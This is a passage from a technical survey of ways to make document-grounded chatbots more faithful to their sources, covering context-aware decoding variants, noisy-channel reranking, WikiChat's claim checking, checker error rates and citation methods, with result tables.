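Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) showed in *AdaCAD* how large this harm can be. They altered passages to agree with the answers Llama-3-70B gave from memory, so there was no conflict to resolve. Ordinary decoding got 88.2% of the questions right, and CAD got 64.0%.

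The failure comes from the formula, which favors words that the document makes more likely. If the model already knows the answer, the document can't raise the answer's probability much, but it can greatly raise the probability of an irrelevant word it contains. Suppose the document lowers the probability of "Monday" from 0.999 to 0.95 and raises that of "free" from 0.001 to 0.05. At a = 1, CAD then gives "free" a probability of about 73%. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a model asked who plays Zooey in a film gave the actor's name under ordinary sampling but the character's full name under CAD.

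CAD also can't detect whether the document is the right one. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a page naming an organisation's former head. If that page ranks first in the search results, relying on it more makes the answer worse.

AdaCAD tries to avoid overcorrection by choosing *a* separately for each token. It sets *a* to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions, which ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they are completely different. In the museum example, this gives *a* ≈ 0.12, which raises "Monday" only to 51%. On the passages that agreed with the model's memory, AdaCAD scored 86.4%, close to ordinary decoding. With swapped answers, it scored 62.8%, higher than ordinary decoding (51.6%) but lower than CAD (79.6%).

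AdaCAD scored 2.4 points higher than ordinary decoding on average across four base models and six datasets. Nearly all of this gain came from the one dataset with swapped answers. On the other five, each model's average was within 0.7 points of ordinary decoding, and two models scored slightly lower. So AdaCAD mostly prevents the damage CAD does, and a developer whose documents rarely contradict the model may gain nothing from it.

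#### Newer versions

Lee and colleagues' method, factorized contrastive decoding (FCD), compares the ordinary prediction with two others. One comes from a prompt with the opposite instruction, and the other from a prompt with an unrelated passage. If ℓ is a token's log-probability under the full prompt, and ℓ_D and ℓ_E are its log-probabilities under these two prompts, the token's score is

ℓ + 1.0 × (ℓ − ℓ_D) + 0.5 × (ℓ − ℓ_E)

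The opposite instruction can have a larger weight because it mainly matters when the passage and the model's memory disagree. The table gives average scores for the same six models:

| Method | False passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| FCD | 67.4 | 75.5 |

FCD kept most of CAD's gain on false passages without the loss on ordinary ones. It also raised the abstention rate on passages that lacked the answer, but only from 44.1% to 50.0%. It takes 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling.

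In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) looked at passages that contain a tempting wrong detail but not the answer. For example, one question was when the United States normalised relations with China. The passage mentions an announcement in 1978, but the right answer is January 1, 1979. Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.4% of such questions correctly with no passage, 36.2% with the passage, and 11.4% with the passage and context-aware decoding.

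Their method also makes two predictions for each token, one with the passage and one without. If the two are similar and the prediction without the passage is confident, the method uses that prediction. Otherwise it normally uses the one with the passage. It scored 66.0%, though this is probably optimistic because the researchers tuned the method on the same model and the same kind of question.

Its successes in this test are correct but not faithful, because the passage doesn't give the date and the model answers from memory.

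All these methods need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't fully provide. Tao and Agrawal found that GPT-5.2 also sometimes gave up correct answers after reading an unhelpful passage, but they couldn't test their remedy on it because they didn't have full access to its token probabilities.

Simpler decoding choices can also affect faithfulness. Stolfo compared random sampling with beam search, which extends several candidate replies at once and keeps the most probable. With Pythia 12B, beam search produced fewer sentences that neither the passages nor the training data supported.

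### Scoring how well the reply predicts the document

Daheim, Thulke and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Factuality in Document-Grounded Dialog Systems Using a Noisy Channel Model*, turned the usual prediction around. They reasoned that a reply based on a document should make it easier to reconstruct the document. Bayes' theorem gives

p(reply | conversation, document) ∝ p(document | conversation, reply) × p(reply | conversation)

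The first factor, the channel model, favours replies that carry information from the document. The second favours replies that fit the conversation. If someone asks whether the museum is open on Monday, "Sounds like a fun day out!" may fit the conversation well, but it does little to help predict the museum's page. "No, it's closed on Mondays" makes the page's first sentence much easier to predict.

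Scoring every possible reply would take far too long. The simpler version, called reranking, has an ordinary model write several complete replies, and then chooses the one with the highest score:

p(document | conversation, reply)^λ₁ × p(reply | conversation)^λ₂

Raising λ₁ makes the system copy more from the document, and raising λ₂ favours fluency. A second version applies the scores to partial replies as the model writes them.

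The table gives scores on Q², the question-based measure of faithfulness, which runs from 0 to 1. The control tokens are the labels described in the previous section:

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Noisy-channel reranking | Control tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personachat | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| DSTC9 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Doc2Dial | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| FaithDial | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
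| Wizard of Wikipedia, new topics | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Reranking helped on all five datasets, usually by 3 to 5 points out of 100, and still helped a little when combined with control tokens. However, the researchers chose λ₁ and λ₂ to maximise Q² scores on separate data, which favours their method on this measure. They also didn't have people rate faithfulness systematically.

The channel model can also miss invented details. "It's closed on Mondays, and adults pay €12" carries as much information from the page as the shorter reply does, and the first factor doesn't directly penalise the invented price. The two scoring models also need training, even if the model that writes the replies doesn't. The version that scores partial replies can take up to ten times the computation.

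### WikiChat

A system can also wait for a complete draft, check each claim and rewrite the reply. The best-known early example is the chatbot that Semnani, Yao and colleagues (2023) describe in *WikiChat*. It answers from Wikipedia in seven stages:

1. A language model writes a search query and notes whether the question concerns a particular time.
2. It extracts the relevant parts of the passages found and summarises them as bullet points.
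3. Separately, it drafts a reply from memory.
4. It splits the draft into self-contained claims, and the system searches for two passages about each claim.
5. It decides whether the passages support the claim, refute it or don't contain enough information. Only supported claims survive.
6. It writes a new reply from the surviving claims and the bullet points from stage 2.
7. It criticises this reply for relevance, naturalness, repetition and errors about time, then revises it.

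If nothing useful remains, the system replies that it isn't sure. With the museum's page as the source, stage 5 would remove "and adults pay €12" from the draft "It closes on Mondays and adults pay €12".

Human annotators checked the claims that the chatbots made in simulated conversations. The table shows how many claims Wikipedia supported:

| Topics | GPT-4 alone | WikiChat with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
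| Most-viewed articles | 94.9% | 98.8% |
| Least-viewed articles | 56.0% | 94.6% |
| Recent events | 47.5% | 98.5% |
| All | 66.1% | 97.3% |

The improvement is very large for obscure and recent topics, but GPT-4 alone had no documents, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking rather than retrieval. A fairer baseline would have given the same GPT-4 the retrieved passages and a simple instruction to use them.

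Some evidence suggests that the check was useful. About a third of the claims in the drafts failed it, and 27% of the claims in the final replies came from draft claims that passed. But neither the bullet points from stage 2 nor the finished reply was checked, so an error in summarising or rewriting could reach the user.

The seven stages were also slow and expensive. A reply took 26.6 seconds, compared with 5.8 for GPT-4 alone. Each claim cost 19.6 cents instead of 0.7, or about 70 cents per reply at an average of 3.6 claims. Semnani and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to imitate all the stages. It took 7.6 seconds to produce a reply and reached 91.1% accuracy.

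In a study with 40 people, WikiChat's claims were accurate 97.9% of the time, and users rated it 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for GPT-4. Six people complained that WikiChat hadn't answered some question directly, but the researchers found that Wikipedia lacked the information. GPT-4 made many false claims in conversations that people had praised, so user ratings alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. The models and prices in the study are now out of date.

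### How often the checkers are wrong

Automatic checkers also make mistakes. Stolfo used an entailment model with 11 billion parameters to decide whether a source supported a sentence, and people agreed with it in 82% of cases. People agreed with the content decisions of Fan and colleagues' judge in about 88% of cases.

Suppose a checker is right about 88% of supported claims and 88% of unsupported ones, and a chatbot makes 100 claims, 10 of them unsupported:

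| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 90 supported claims | 79 | 11 |
| 10 unsupported claims | 1 | 9 |

The checker catches nine of the ten errors, but more than half of the claims it rejects are supported. If its mistakes are independent, a reply with five supported claims has only a 53% chance (0.88⁵) of passing with none rejected. False alarms make up a larger share of rejections when the chatbot makes fewer errors.

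In a correction loop, the model rewrites a rejected claim until the checker accepts it, which gives unsupported claims more chances to pass. An unsupported claim has a 12% chance of passing each check, so a model that keeps producing new unsupported versions has a 32% chance of getting one through in three attempts. The loop should therefore allow only one or two attempts before deleting the claim or abstaining.

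Smaller detectors need less computation to run on every reply. Developers can train them on labelled collections such as RAGTruth, or on the answering model's internal signals. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) describes compact detectors that use features of the model's attention, which can be collected with little extra computation. A company that accesses a model only through a commercial service can't use these detectors because the service doesn't expose the attention scores.

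The same paper also uses language models as judges. One of its prompts gives the judge the question, the evidence and the reply, and asks for a one-word verdict. It counts a reply as hallucinated if it contains anything incorrect, fabricated or unsupported by the evidence. A one-word verdict is quick to produce but doesn't show which claim to fix. The definition is also so broad that a judge might accept a statement because it is true, even though the evidence doesn't contain it, such as the Irish town in the One Direction answer.

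### Citations

A citation leaves some of the checking to the user. A system can attach one in three main ways:

- The model writes the citation along with the sentence. Some models have special training for this, such as Self-Cite, which *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes as a model that cites the provided text for each sentence.
- The system writes the answer first and then searches for a passage that supports each sentence.
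- The system starts from exact quotes, as ACL-Verbatim does, so each part of the answer already has a source.

The first method often produces citations that don't support the sentence, as Fan and colleagues found with web search. The problem is older than the models they tested. Semnani and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the pages Bing Chat retrieved supported only 58.7% of the facts it stated.

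A model can answer correctly but cite the wrong evidence. This happened frequently when *CiteVQA* (2026) asked leading models 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs and required them to point to the part of the page that contained the evidence. A test that scored only the answers would have missed these errors, and a user who followed the citation would have found nothing there to confirm the answer.

Citations added after an answer is written can mislead in a different way. Suppose the chatbot invents an adult price of €15, and the system then finds another museum's page that lists the same price. The link makes the invented price look well researched. Even if the page belongs to the right museum, the citation shows only that the answer has support, and the model may still have guessed. That may not matter to a user who just wants the price, but it matters to a developer, because the same model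 will guess again when no page supports its answer.

Removing a passage and asking again can show whether a model relies on it. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* did this with evidence inside documents. Depending on the dataset, GPT-4 classified 81% to 95% of documents correctly with the evidence supplied and 53% to 72% with it hidden. If an answer stays the same after its cited passage is removed, it probably came from the model's memory or from elsewhere in the prompt. Running this test on every live reply would at least double the cost, but a developer could run it on a sample.

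### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what access they need, and they catch different errors:

| Method | Access to the answering model | Extra time or cost | Best at catching | Often misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction | Text only | Almost none | Some answers from memory | Many of the same errors |
| Quoting first | Text only | About 10 times the time in one test | Answers with no quotable evidence | Real quotes that don't support the answer |
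| CAD and FCD | Token probabilities | 2 to 3 times the computation | Old facts that contradict the document | Missing answers, wrong documents |
| Noisy-channel reranking | Several candidate replies | Several replies plus two scoring models | Vague replies that ignore the document | Unsupported additions |
| Claim-by-claim check | Text only | 4.6 times the delay in WikiChat | Additions and inventions | Errors the checker shares |
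| Citations | Text only | Little, or one more search | Errors that a user takes the trouble to check | Everything else |

Additions are the most common kind of unsupported claim in RAGTruth, and a claim-by-claim check is the only method in the table that directly targets them. It also adds the most noticeable delay in a conversation. The checker can't check a claim until it is complete, so the chatbot must either keep the user waiting or show text that it may have to withdraw.

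None of the methods reliably detects when a search has returned the wrong page, such as last year's price list. Showing the document's date next to the citation takes almost no work and would at least let the parent notice that the list is out of date.
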